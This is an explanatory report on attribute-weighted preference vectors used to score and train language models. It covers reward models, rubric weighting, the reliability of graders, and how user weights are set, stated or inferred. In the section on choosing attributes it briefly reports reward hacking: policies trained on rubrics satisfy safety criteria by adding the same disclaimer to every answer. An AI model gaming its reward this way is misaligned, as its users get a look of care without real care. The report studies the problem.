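# Attribute-weighted preference vectors for scoring AI responses, and whose values they count

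## How an attribute-weighted score works

An attribute-weighted score is a number that rates how good a language model's response is for a particular user or group. A grader marks the response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and caution. The score is the sum of these marks, each multiplied by a weight for how much the user or group cares about that quality. Developers average these scores over many questions and people, then use the result to compare or train models. People can reasonably dispute who picks the qualities and sets the weights, and how much each person counts in the average.

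### Human feedback and the reward model

A language model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several stages, together called post-training, which include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

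The classic recipe has three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Then they ask people which of two responses to the same question they prefer, and use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a number instead of a word. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The single number or ranking that guides training or selection is the alignment signal. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but according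 to Lambert, RLHF still dominates the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

One number per response works well if people mostly want the same thing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. These disagreements are common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators agree 63 to 73 percent of the time across three well-known sources of feedback data, compared with about 50 percent by chance, and attributes most of the disagreement to real differences in preference. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal.

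Averaging judgments removes random mistakes, but when people want different things, it settles a dispute between them, and nobody can tell from the resulting reward how it was settled. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary training on pooled judgments implicitly applies a voting rule.

### Attributes, weights and a running example

Grading several qualities separately brings some of this disagreement into the open. An attribute is a quality on which someone grades a response, such as helpfulness, caution or brevity. The grade on one attribute is an attribute score. A preference vector is a list of weights, one per attribute, that says how much a user or group cares about each. With d attributes, the weighted score u is

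u = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + ... + wd sd

where s1 to sd are the attribute scores and w1 to wd the weights. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to 1, so that each one reads as a share of the user's total concern.

Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, use this formula and state its assumption that users share the attribute scores and differ only in their weights. Under this assumption, two people can disagree about how much caution matters but not about whether a given response is cautious, though real people disagree about both. *Diffusion Reward Models* notes that opinions still vary within each attribute after such a split, so the attributes show only part of the disagreement.

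A weight is also different from a target level, which is how much of an attribute a user wants. For example, a user may want very little jargon and care a great deal about that preference. The plain weighted sum cannot represent a target level, because more of any attribute with a positive weight always raises the score.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two common painkillers together, and there are three possible responses. R1 answers fully and adds few warnings, R2 consists mostly of warnings, and R3 is in between. Each response is scored from 0 to 10 on two attributes, helpfulness and caution. Group A cares mainly about helpfulness and has the preference vector (0.8, 0.2). Group B cares more about caution and has (0.3, 0.7).

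| Response | Helpfulness | Caution | Weighted score, group A | Weighted score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| R2 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| R3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.15 |

For group A, R1 scores 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 + 0.8 = 8.0. For group B, it scores 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.7 + 2.8 = 5.5. The groups agree on every grade in the table but rank the three responses in opposite orders. With only two attributes, a user's weight on helpfulness also determines their weight on caution, because the two add up to 1. Users prefer R1 to R2 if their weight on helpfulness is above 5/9 (about 0.56) and R2 if it is below.

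Without the attributes, the votes don't show this structure. If half of the annotators come from each group and they only say which of two responses is better, the votes on every pair in the table split evenly. A reward model trained only on those votes has no basis for ranking any of the three responses above another, and the data would look the same if no annotator had a preference.

### From graded responses to one signal

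Getting from a table like this to a single alignment signal takes six steps, and each contains a choice.

1. Choose the attributes. A third one, such as brevity, would have to take some of its weight from helpfulness or caution.
2. Grade the responses. The grader may be a person, a trained model or a language model acting as judge, and another grader might give R1 a 6 for caution.
3. Set the weights. Designers can write them down or estimate them from data about what people prefer.
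4. Rescale scores or weights so that they can be added or compared, which is called normalisation. If caution ran from 0 to 100 and helpfulness from 0 to 10, the sum would mostly measure caution.
5. Average over questions. A set full of medical questions gives caution more to do than a set of recipe requests.
6. Combine the groups. This takes a group share, the weight of each whole group, and an aggregation rule, such as the mean or the minimum, and different rules can pick different winners from the same table.

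Weighting the attributes and averaging over prompts give the same result in either order, because both operations are linear. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) defines the objective for a model as the weighted score averaged over prompts, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and then rewrites the first part as a weighted sum of average attribute scores. A developer who has stored a model's average helpfulness and average caution can therefore calculate its average weighted score for any new preference vector without grading anything again.

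The shortcut fails if a developer transforms the scores nonlinearly before adding them, for instance by capping very high ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) therefore treats weighting and aggregation as separate decisions. Weights scale each criterion's contribution, while the aggregation method determines how each score enters the total. The paper uses "aggregation" for combining criteria within one response, whereas in this report an aggregation rule combines across people or groups. Adding the raw scores is the default, though nonlinear methods are common.

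A judge model can also produce a score without an explicit sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two designs. In one, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and a formula weights and normalises the results so that scores are comparable across prompts with different numbers of criteria. In the other, the judge model receives all the criteria, with their weights described in words, and returns one overall number. Developers using the second design don't have to tune numerical weights, but they also have no formula showing how much each criterion counted relative to the others.

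### Ranking, training and adapting

The same score can rank models, train one model for everybody, or adapt a model to one user. Ranking changes the least because the score only orders existing responses or the models that wrote them. For evaluation, for example, *ProSocialAlign* (2025) prompts a judge model to score two answers on empathy, truthfulness, helpfulness, non-judgmental attitude and sensitivity, given a preferred distribution over the five that sums to 1. A different distribution may change which answer wins without changing either answer.

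In training, the policy moves towards whatever scores well. Much current work scores responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, often written for a single question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, which is the formula above with criteria in place of attributes.

A setting that Halpern and colleagues write as β controls how far a gap in scores moves the policy. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for a response is its starting probability times e^(β × score), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If the three responses from the table start out equally likely and the model is trained on group A's scores with β = 1, R1 appears about 76 percent of the time, R3 15 percent and R2 8 percent. With β = 2, R1 rises to 95 percent and R2, the favourite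 of group B, falls to about 1 percent, so training can almost eliminate a group's favourite response even when it loses narrowly in the ranking.

Adapting the model to each user avoids imposing one user's weights on another, but it requires finding out each user's weights. Oh and colleagues estimate them from a series of comparisons, arguing that people find it hard to express their priorities as exact numbers. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a language model reads a user's past choices, infers weighted criteria from them, and uses those criteria to score new responses.

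Other systems feed the preference vector to the model along with the question, so one model can serve everyone. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the standard way to train such a model is to maximise its expected weighted score over a distribution of preference vectors. Developers still have to choose that distribution, and training gives more weight to serving users whose vectors come up often.

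### Where the method comes from

Decision analysts were adding up weighted attributes decades before anyone scored chatbot responses this way. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, calls the procedure additive weighting. The worked example compares three fictitious weapon systems on six attributes, with weights that range from 0.10 for range to 0.25 for accuracy and sum to 1. The systems score 6.5, 4.6 and 6.7, so the third ranks highest by a narrow margin.

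MacCrimmon thought the method powerful provided that the weights are meaningful, the attribute values are numerical and comparable, and no attribute's worth depends on the level of another. A missile with very high explosive yield and very poor accuracy breaks the last condition, because it scores points for yield even though it will probably miss the target. MacCrimmon added that people who used the method seldom checked these conditions. Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, credit a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with helping to establish multi-attribute value theory as a discipline.

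Researchers in reinforcement learning used the same sum for agents with several goals. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent receives a list of rewards, which are combined into one number using weights that sum to 1. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues criticised the usual way of producing that number. An engineer sets rewards and penalties, watches the agent, and adjusts them until its behaviour seems acceptable. For a reservoir that has to generate power, water crops and prevent floods, this leaves the engineer guessing at trade-offs that the government should decide. Hayes and colleagues wanted decision-makers to see the achievable outcomes first and then choose among them.

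Researchers began training attribute-based reward models of this kind for language models in about 2023, when suitable datasets appeared. For HelpSteer, human annotators graded 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on both datasets and used it to build a method called Directional Preference Alignment. The work is now dated, and the method was tested on Mistral-7B, a small model of that period, but it is an early example of the whole procedure applied to a language model.

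The user's preference vector in this method is a direction, so its squared entries sum to 1 and may be negative before squaring. The vector (0.8, −0.6), for example, rewards helpfulness and penalises verbosity. It can be converted to the more usual form, in which weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Since the reward model grades from 0 to 100, we can define brevity as 100 minus verbosity and give it a weight of 0.6. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.4, gives about 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.43 for brevity, which ranks all responses in the same order as the original vector.

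An earlier system, SteerLM, used target levels instead of a direction. A user could request a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, and the output could become unpredictable if no such summary was possible. Using a direction avoids this problem because the model only has to give the best response available.

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues drew five vectors and had the model write 16 responses per vector, keeping the response with the highest weighted score for each. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses, with the vector written into its instructions, and repeated the process over four rounds. They drew the vectors uniformly from a range between pure helpfulness and an equal balance of helpfulness and brevity, so the preferences used in training were the researchers' assumption about what users want.

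On 2,000 validation prompts, the resulting model offered better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than both SteerLM and a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues' own reward model graded those responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4-turbo, their model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the two graders had different preferences.

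## Choosing the attributes and grading responses on them

Someone has to list the attributes before anyone can set weights, and an attribute that isn't on the list has weight zero for every user. If the designers in the painkiller example grade only helpfulness, both groups put all their weight on it, and R1 wins for both with a score of 9. R2 comes last with 5, although group B still cares about caution and preferred R2 to R1 by 2.3 points when the score included it.

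Researchers usually write the list of attributes themselves. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, took some of their 15 attributes from earlier papers and got others by prompting language models. They call this list a general starting point for simple conversations.

A dataset can also fix the list of attributes for everyone who trains on it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes of the original HelpSteer dataset, which don't include caution. Annotators could flag unsafe content, but they didn't grade responses on safety, so users can't give it a weight. The roughly 1,000 annotators were all based in the United States, and the researchers removed prompts in languages other than English.

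Omissions from the list matter more in training than in ranking, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the list rewards. In the training rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined, 90.2 percent of the weight went to things a response should contain and 8.6 percent to things it should avoid. A designer can list the facts and disclaimers that belong in an answer, but can hardly list every way in which an answer might be misleading, bloated or overconfident. After training, models did much better on criteria for what to include, but the same or worse on criteria for what to avoid. A model can satisfy a safety criterion by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

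### More is better, or close to a target

For some attributes, such as correctness, nearly everyone wants as much as possible, so the grade can simply measure the amount. This doesn't work for jargon, because a reader may want some but not the maximum. Suppose a doctor and a patient ask about the two painkillers, and a grader measures jargon from 0 to 10, where the doctor wants level 8 and the patient wants level 2. A plain weighted sum would make level 10 best for the doctor and, with a negative weight, level 0 best for the patient, even if a level 0 answer has to leave out the name of the drug.

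Grading each response on how close it is to the user's target level solves this. One rule is to start at 10 points and subtract the distance between the response's level and the target. A response at level 8 gets 10 for the doctor and 4 for the patient.

Each attribute needs a weight as well as a target, because the same mismatch can matter more to one person than to another. The doctor can read plain language without trouble and might give jargon a weight of 0.1, while the patient can't follow technical language and might give it 0.5. An answer written for the other person misses the target by 6 points in both cases, but it lowers the weighted score by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points for the doctor and 0.5 × 6 = 3 points for the patient.

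Scoring by closeness also makes averages harder to reuse. Half of a model's answers might have jargon level 2 and half level 8, for an average of 5. Every answer would be 3 points off for a user who wants level 5, even though the average matches the target. A developer therefore has to grade each response against each target before averaging.

### PrefDisco and its invented users

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that combines all of these parts. It gives each user a separate preference profile for each question. The profile lists the relevant attributes, with a target level v and a weight w for each, and the weights sum to 1. Profiles depend on the question because the same person may want a medical explanation in precise terminology when revising for an exam, but in plain words during their own medical emergency.

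The alignment score for a response r is

PrefAlign(r) = w1 g1(r, v1) + w2 g2(r, v2) + ... + wd gd(r, vd)

where each g is a grade from 0 to 5 for how well the response fits the target level on that attribute. The rubrics that Li and colleagues actually use run from 1 to 5, so the lowest possible score is 1. Correctness stays outside the sum. A successful response has to be correct and also score as high as possible on PrefAlign.

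Language models create nearly everything else, starting with 100 personas, each with an age, occupation, personality and areas of expertise. For each pairing of persona and problem, a model proposes attributes that might matter to that person, some about expertise and the rest about personal taste. It then picks a target level for each attribute and rates the attribute's importance from 1 to 5. Using another prompt, a model writes a rubric for each attribute, fitted to the target level. This work is split at random among GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, one attribute at a time.

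One published rubric, for a user who wants terminology at level 2, gives 1 point for highly technical language, 3 for occasional unnecessary terms and 5 for plain language throughout. A response at level 0 would presumably also get 5 points, so the rubric rewards less jargon rather than closeness to level 2. The template for expertise attributes comes closer to scoring how well a response matches the level the user wants, because it penalises explanations that are too basic as well as those that are too advanced.

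One of the personas is a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who asks for help with a percentage problem. The profile has 23 attributes, including "Explanation Depth", "Gardening Growth Analogies" and "Cultural Context". Each attribute's weight is its importance rating divided by the sum of all the ratings, which is 92. An attribute rated 5 therefore has a weight of about 0.054, and one rated 1 has a weight of about 0.011. A correct but generic solution from Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 2.82. It earned full marks for its clear steps but only 1 point on each of ten attributes, including analogies and visual style.

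This way of setting weights limits how much weight a single attribute can have. With 23 attributes rated from 1 to 5, the largest possible weight is 5/27, or about 0.19, for an attribute rated 5 when all the others are rated 1. A profile therefore can't represent a user who cares about almost nothing except plain language.

Three graduate students in computer science checked the language model's choice of relevant attributes. For each of 20 scenarios, they saw 20 attributes, half of which the model had classed as relevant, and marked each one as relevant or not. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.463, which Li and colleagues consider moderate agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect).

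They also report that the average annotator's accuracy against the majority vote was 61.5 percent. That can't be right, because at least two of three people are always in the majority on a yes-or-no question, so the average can't fall below 66.7 percent. If the figure instead compares the language model's choices with the human majority, the model did only modestly better than a coin flip. The check covered which attributes were relevant, but not their target levels or weights.

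### What PrefDisco found

Li and colleagues tested 21 models on ten existing benchmarks covering mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning. They took 100 problems from each benchmark and paired each problem with ten personas, for a total of 10,000 scenarios. The newest models they tested date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best.

The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the problem and gave a generic answer. In the second, they could question a simulated user for up to five turns before answering. In the third, they received the full profile. Li and colleagues then placed the answers from the second condition on a scale where 0 is as good as the generic answer and 100 is as good as the answer with the full profile.

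In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0 percent), the result was negative, meaning that asking the user questions led to a worse fit than not trying to personalise. The paper describes this as 29.0 percent of personalisation attempts, but each combination summarises many conversations, so the share of individual answers that got worse could be higher or lower. The best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, reached only 40.3.

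Part of the explanation is that the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Asking more questions correlated with better alignment overall (0.445), but when Li and colleagues forced models to ask a fixed number, additional questions reduced alignment on mathematics and science tasks. The test is also hard by design, because the simulated user answers each question with as little information as possible, and a few short answers can't reveal 20 or more target levels.

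Personalisation also reduced accuracy, from 65.2 percent for generic answers to 61.8 percent with the full profile and 60.1 percent after questioning. Li and colleagues attribute this to the added demand of following preferences while reasoning. The instructions may also have contributed, since models given the full profile were told that matching the preferences was their "primary goal".

No real person supplied any of these weights. A high PrefAlign score means that one language model rated a response as fitting the preferences another language model assigned to an invented person. The benchmark can still compare how well models find out and follow a given set of preferences, even unrealistic ones. But it can't show whether a real flower arranger in Hanoi would like the preferred answer, or would want gardening analogies in a percentage problem. If the language models rely on stereotypes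 about age, nationality or occupation, the weights will reflect those stereotypes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not capture how real people express preferences.

### Counting the same quality twice

The flower arranger's profile also includes "Preferred Format" and "Visual Learning Style". The judge gave the generic answer 1 point on each, both times because it contained no diagrams or other visuals. An answer graded 5 on both would score about 0.43 points higher, roughly twice the gain it would get if the profile had only one of the two. Li and colleagues asked a language model to remove redundant attributes, but another of their profiles still has "Step-by-Step Breakdown" and "Systematic Breakdown", each with a weight of 0.054.

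Overlap of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose group B rates each attribute's importance separately and gives helpfulness a 3 and caution a 7, which produces its usual weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The designers then add "informativeness", and later "relevance". Group B also gives each of these a 3, and every response gets the same grade on them as on helpfulness.

| Attributes on the list | Combined weight of helpfulness and its copies | R1 | R2 |
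|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, caution | 3/10 = 0.30 | 5.50 | 7.80 |
| The same plus informativeness | 6/13 = 0.46 | 6.31 | 7.15 |
| The same plus informativeness and relevance | 9/16 = 0.56 | 6.81 | 6.75 |

Adding one copy gives helpfulness twice as much influence relative to caution as group B intended. Adding a second makes R1 win, even though group B's opinions and the grades haven't changed. This wouldn't happen if group B divided a fixed amount of weight among the attributes and noticed that three of them were nearly the same.

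It can be hard to tell whether two attributes are the same. In HelpSteer2, the grades for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so a score that includes both mostly counts one thing twice. But a correlation depends on the responses in the sample, and an answer can be correct and still useless. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing one criterion and checking whether anything goes unchecked. If only the distribution of points changes, the criterion was redundant. Under this test, a criterion can depend on another without being redundant. For example, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two checks measure different things.

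*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the worse of two answers about longer opening hours wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. The paper proposes having a language model compare the criteria in pairs by importance and calculating the weights from the results. On six benchmarks, this predicted human preferences better than equal weights did. The method may still double count, because the model might call two overlapping criteria equally important, and each would still get its own weight.

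*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria during training so that the policy doesn't learn to exploit any of them. Overlap makes this less effective, because if a requirement appears twice and each copy has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both are left out only 25 percent of the time. The method therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together, but when a group stays in, its members still count separately.

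*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) keeps the overlap on purpose. It has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact duplicates, because a concern that several roles raise independently may be important. That is reasonable if repetition is the main sign of importance. But if users have already stated how important each attribute is, overlapping criteria count their answer more than once.

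### How reliable the grades are

An error in a grade changes scores most for the people who care most about that attribute. The grader in the example gave R1 a 4 for caution. If another grader gives it a 6, its score rises from 8.0 to 8.4 for group A, but from 5.5 to 6.9 for group B. R1 then overtakes R3 in group B's ranking.

Human graders agree much more on some attributes than on others. In the final version of HelpSteer2, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. These figures are partly the result of filtering. The researchers kept the three most similar sets of grades for each response and dropped samples with large disagreements about helpfulness, which excluded about half of all annotations. They recognise that this removes careless work but also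 some grades from people who simply saw the response differently.

Language models now do much of this grading, with mixed results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade one criterion at a time. On the HelpSteer2 attributes, the three judges matched the human grade exactly in 39.2 to 54.6 percent of cases. A constant guess would have matched it in 60.0 percent. The human grades cluster together, which favours constant guessing, and the judges didn't have the annotators' original instructions. They did better on yes-or-no criteria, matching human labels in 70 to 80 percent of cases on two other datasets.

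Using several judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On HelpSteer2, the three language models and a cheaper classifier scored 0.66 for agreement with one another on a similar kappa scale, but only 0.31 for agreement with the human labels. The same thing happened when Rao and Callison-Burch used more expensive models. A developer who sees several judges agree could easily take their agreement as evidence that the grade is right.

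The choice of judge and the prompt design also affect the grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 judges and found that their average scores for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although all the judges correlated about equally well with human scores. A constant difference does no harm when one judge grades every response, but it matters if the judge changes partway through. Updating a model to a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models and described them as broadly trustworthy in aggregate, but changing only the rating scale could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

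Judges can also fail to grade attributes independently. When a judge grades several attributes in a single call, its general impression of the text influences all the grades, which psychologists call a halo effect. The grades for distinct attributes then partly duplicate one another. Sunkavalli halved the effect by using a separate call for each attribute, and found no credible evidence that it was stronger in language models than in trained human graders.

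Asking for one overall verdict doesn't avoid these problems. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' grades on individual criteria explained 10 to 74 percent of the variation in their overall verdicts, depending on the model. The rest came from noise or from something outside the stated criteria.

Grades seem more dependable when there is something definite to check. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tested whether judges' results change when the scale is reversed, and suggests that criteria hold up better when they refer to something external. In a small study of explanations for software failures, *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that judges agreed with people in 74 to 88 percent of cases on causes and recommended actions, but in only about 58 percent on brevity. The human raters were never unanimous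 about brevity. People may want different lengths, in which case a better judge wouldn't help and the grade would need a target length for each user.

Personal criteria are a harder test because a judge can't rely on a general idea of quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question has a rubric of about five things its user wanted covered. A language model wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. Human annotators gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on general quality, although the second was somewhat less helpful.

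Without the rubric, no reward model picked the right response more than 75.94 percent of the time in any of the three subject areas, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ma and colleagues think the models beat chance because some personal wishes, such as clear structure, are widely shared. Given the user's rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 97.8 to 99.1 percent. General reward models given the user's past questions instead of the rubric were less accurate than when given neither. Accuracy recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first turned this history into a rubric. These systems therefore found it much harder to work out what a user wants than to judge responses once they had been told.

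A judge model with the rubric also picked the same response as the human annotators in 97.5 percent of pairs. This is much better than the results on HelpSteer2, but the task is easier because one response in each pair was written to fail. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave those responses an average score of 0.12 and the others 0.97, while the judge gave them 0.39 and 0.86. The gap between the judge's averages was only a little over half the gap between the human averages, and a weighted score depends on the size of the gap as well as on which response scores higher.

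## Where the weights of users and groups come from

A developer can set the weights in a preference vector, people can state them, a system can infer them from people's choices, or a researcher can invent them for simulated users. The method largely determines whose priorities the score reflects.

### Weights set by the developer

A developer can try different weights and keep the ones that do best on some test. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this in 2024 at the chip company NVIDIA with the attributes of HelpSteer2. Their reward model grades every response on all five attributes, and they combined three of the grades into a "goodness score":

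goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Complexity and verbosity have a weight of zero. The other three weights sum to 1.9, so their shares of the total are about 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24. The grades for helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same in this dataset, so about three quarters of the weight goes to what is almost a single quality.

These weights most clearly separated better responses from worse ones on prompts from RewardBench, a test for reward models. Each of its 2,985 tasks has a prompt, a response that should win and one that should lose. The weights are therefore those that best reproduce the benchmark's labels, and they may differ from what any particular user would choose.

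The NVIDIA researchers then used the score to train models. In one experiment, a model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the responses to each prompt with the highest and lowest goodness became a training pair, one to imitate and one to avoid. In another, the score served as the reward for reinforcement learning. They also trained a model with SteerLM, setting its target levels to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and to 2 for complexity and verbosity, because that produced better responses than setting all five to 4.

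A fixed list applies the same weights to every question. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) considered this too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer but hardly matters for a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, scores responses on 19 attributes from eight datasets. A small neural network, the gating network, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1.

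They first trained the model to predict the attribute grades, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. Most attributes favoured long responses, so they then subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, just large enough to remove the correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Finally, they froze the grading part and trained the gating network on ten datasets of pairwise comparisons, adjusting its weights so that the preferred response in each pair tended to score higher.

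On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and 89.3 for an NVIDIA model about 40 times its size. All three models are now old. ArmoRM has no single list of weights that a developer could publish, because a gating network changes the weights with each prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, warns that using any single set of weights to represent the gating network would be misleading.

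The gating network receives the question but not the identity of the person asking it, so groups A and B get the same weights when they both ask about the two painkillers. If those weights are (0.3, 0.7), R2 has the highest score for everyone, at 7.8, even though group A ranks it last.

The developers who picked the ten datasets and the labellers who judged the comparisons share control over these weights. GPT-4 labelled the 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the largest dataset, and about 200 annotators in the United States labelled the 37,000 from HelpSteer. Other developers may then adopt the result without revisiting those choices or judgments. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), for example, uses ArmoRM to choose the best of several rewritten texts.

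### Weights people state

Another way to set the weights is to ask the people concerned. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Of these, 124 were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 came from Prolific, a platform for online studies. On a scale up to 5, respondents rated the importance of five qualities in therapy: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for the patient's autonomy.

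Empathy was the top priority for 62.7 percent of them, but the average ratings of the five qualities all fell between 4.16 and 4.35. If the researchers had divided each average by the sum of the five averages, as PrefDisco does with its importance ratings, every quality would have received a weight between 0.19 and 0.21, and the weights would have barely reflected the priority on empathy.

Beikzadeh and colleagues used the ratings to build simulated patients, not as weights. They turned 150 of the respondents into written profiles, which included age, diagnoses, attitudes to AI and the five ratings, and had GPT-5 play these patients. They then had Mistral-7B write five replies to each of 2,379 Reddit posts by people seeking help. Fifty simulated patients ranked the replies on one quality at a time. A reply gained 10 points for each first place and lost 10 for each last place, and the replies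 with the highest and lowest totals became a training pair for that quality.

Each ranking covered a single quality, so the importance ratings could not directly affect how much each quality counted relative to the others. A patient who rated trust at 4.5 and empathy at 4.0 still produced one ranking for each, and the two counted equally.

The researchers set that balance themselves. They added safety, which patients hadn't rated, because they regard it as a clinical requirement. In their first experiment, they weighted empathy and safety at 0.5 each and trained the model with a multi-objective version of DPO. A second experiment used all five surveyed qualities plus safety, but the paper doesn't report its weights.

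Fifty other simulated patients judged the results. In the first experiment, a model trained only on empathy won 93.6 percent of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8 percent on safety. The model with equal weights won 77.6 percent on empathy and 62.6 percent on safety. It also beat the untrained model on safety by 69.8 to 29.7 percent, but in the second experiment this advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues explain that adding objectives leaves less training pressure for each one. They call safety non-negotiable, but a weighted sum allows gains on other objectives to offset losses on safety.

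Six licensed clinicians then compared the six-quality model with the untrained Mistral-7B on 100 questions, without knowing which model wrote which reply. They preferred the trained model on every criterion, but by smaller margins for safety and overall preference than for the five surveyed qualities. The paper's agreement figures imply that, on overall preference, a majority favoured the trained model on 64 questions and the untrained one on 27, with 9 ties. The clinicians' agreement on overall preference was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.048).

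That result is evidence for the training as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the surveyed priorities, because the comparison model had no therapeutic training and no version of the model used different weights for the same six qualities. The patients also had limited power over the outcome. They could say how much they valued each of five qualities, but the researchers had taken that list from clinical literature, and they decided what to add and how to balance the qualities. Respondents control the weights only if the researchers commit to a rule that turns answers into weights. Even then, what people say they value may not match what they reward.

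### Weights inferred from choices

Each choice between two responses gives some information about the weights behind it. The usual link between choices and weights is the Bradley-Terry model, which says that a user prefers one response to another with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the difference between their weighted scores for that user. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a large gap gives near certainty.

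Suppose a new user has either group A's weights or group B's, and the system assigns each a probability of 50 percent. It shows the user R1 and R2. With group A's weights, R1's score exceeds R2's by 8.0 − 5.8 = 2.2, and the user would pick R1 with probability 0.90. With group B's weights, the difference is 5.5 − 7.8 = −2.3, and the probability is 0.09. If the user picks R1, the probability that they belong to group A rises from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.09), or about 91 percent.

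Showing R1 and R3 instead would have revealed less about the user's group. Group A picks R1 over R3 with probability 0.83 and group B with probability 0.34, so a choice of R1 would have raised the chance that the user belongs to group A to only 71 percent. Selecting questions well therefore reduces the number a system needs to ask.

Oh and colleagues apply this to named attributes. They pick each pair of responses so that, given what is known so far, the user is about equally likely to choose either one. In the two-attribute example, a user who prefers R1 to R2 probably has a helpfulness weight above 5/9. If all weights seemed equally plausible at the start, the next pair should separate users above and below about 0.78, halfway between 5/9 and 1. People sometimes choose inconsistently, so the method makes weights below 5/9 less probable without excluding them, and later choices can make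 them more probable again.

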